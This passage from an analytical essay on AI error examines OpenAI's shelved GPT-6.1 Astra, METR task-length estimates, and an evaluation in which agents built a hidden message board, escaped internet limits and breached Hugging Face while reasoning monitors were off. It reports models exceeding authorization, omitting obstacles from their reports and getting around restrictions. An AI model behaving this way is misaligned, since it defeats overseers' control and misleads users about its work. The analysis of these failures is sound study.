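OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when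 that was unsafe. The company had to trade persistence against caution, since a model that gives up less easily is also more likely to go too far.

OpenAI found the fault before customers did, so one could see the shelving as a sign of maturity. It released its next version on November 17. By then it had briefly paused training its most capable systems, then resumed with their internet access cut off (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of this kind. A user who accepts an incomplete report may later be blamed for not checking it.

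Measurements of long tasks point the same way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task, measured in a skilled person's working time, a model can complete half the time and 80 percent of the time. In late 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5's limits at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent limit would have been

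289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 93 minutes

so it failed on short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, and these estimates are uncertain and cover mostly software work. Still, even the stricter limit accepts one failure in five. Many failures do no harm, because the user can see that a program doesn't run, but then the user is the safeguard against the machine's faults.

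AI may have reached this stage sooner for some tasks than for others. In the medical-advice experiment, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when used alone, so most failures to name one came from the exchange between person and machine.

### Users, systems or developers

AI users may matter more than operators did. They are untrained, they choose tasks nobody has analyzed, and they often set an agent's permissions themselves, which would be an engineer's job in a chemical plant. An agent can also turn one wrong instruction into many wrong actions. Suppose someone takes 1,000 small actions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. An agent then takes over the work, and the person gives it 10 instructions a day, each leading to 100 actions. If they get 1 in 1,000 instructions wrong, they make an error only once in 100 days, but it produces 100 wrong actions. The average is still one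 wrong action a day, but the person has less chance to notice a problem while it is small.

The opposite argument is that users will have less and less to do. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a system that works by itself across browsers, spreadsheets and other programs, so people can stop using a mouse or keyboard if they wish. Those people would no longer click the wrong button, and a good enough system would question a bad instruction. This would remove slips sooner than mistakes, because somebody still has to decide what the system is for. The argument also assumes that the system stays within what the user authorized, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of that.

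Another answer is that developers and deployers, the organizations that put AI systems into use, matter most. The Idaho analysts found four latent errors for every active one in near misses at American nuclear plants, and OpenAI's record before and during the breach shows a similar pattern. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

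| 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed Artifactory | Security staff closed one route, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service; evaluations resumed |
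| July 8–13 | Agents rebuilt the board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on this test |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another agent got around a restriction on internet access. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

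CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes California's attorney general blaming the breach on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, OpenAI's culture explains less of the breach, although several labs could share the same pressures.

The number of people each error reaches is a stronger reason to think upstream errors matter most than a list of missed warnings, which is compiled in hindsight and does not prove the point. An employee who pastes a wrong figure into a report usually harms one company, while a developer who trains a model to persist when it should stop affects everyone who uses that model.

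The groups also overlap, because the OpenAI staff who ran the evaluations were both developers and authorized users of the models. The decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue was an error of judgment by people on duty, much like the decision at Three Mile Island to cut back the emergency pumps.
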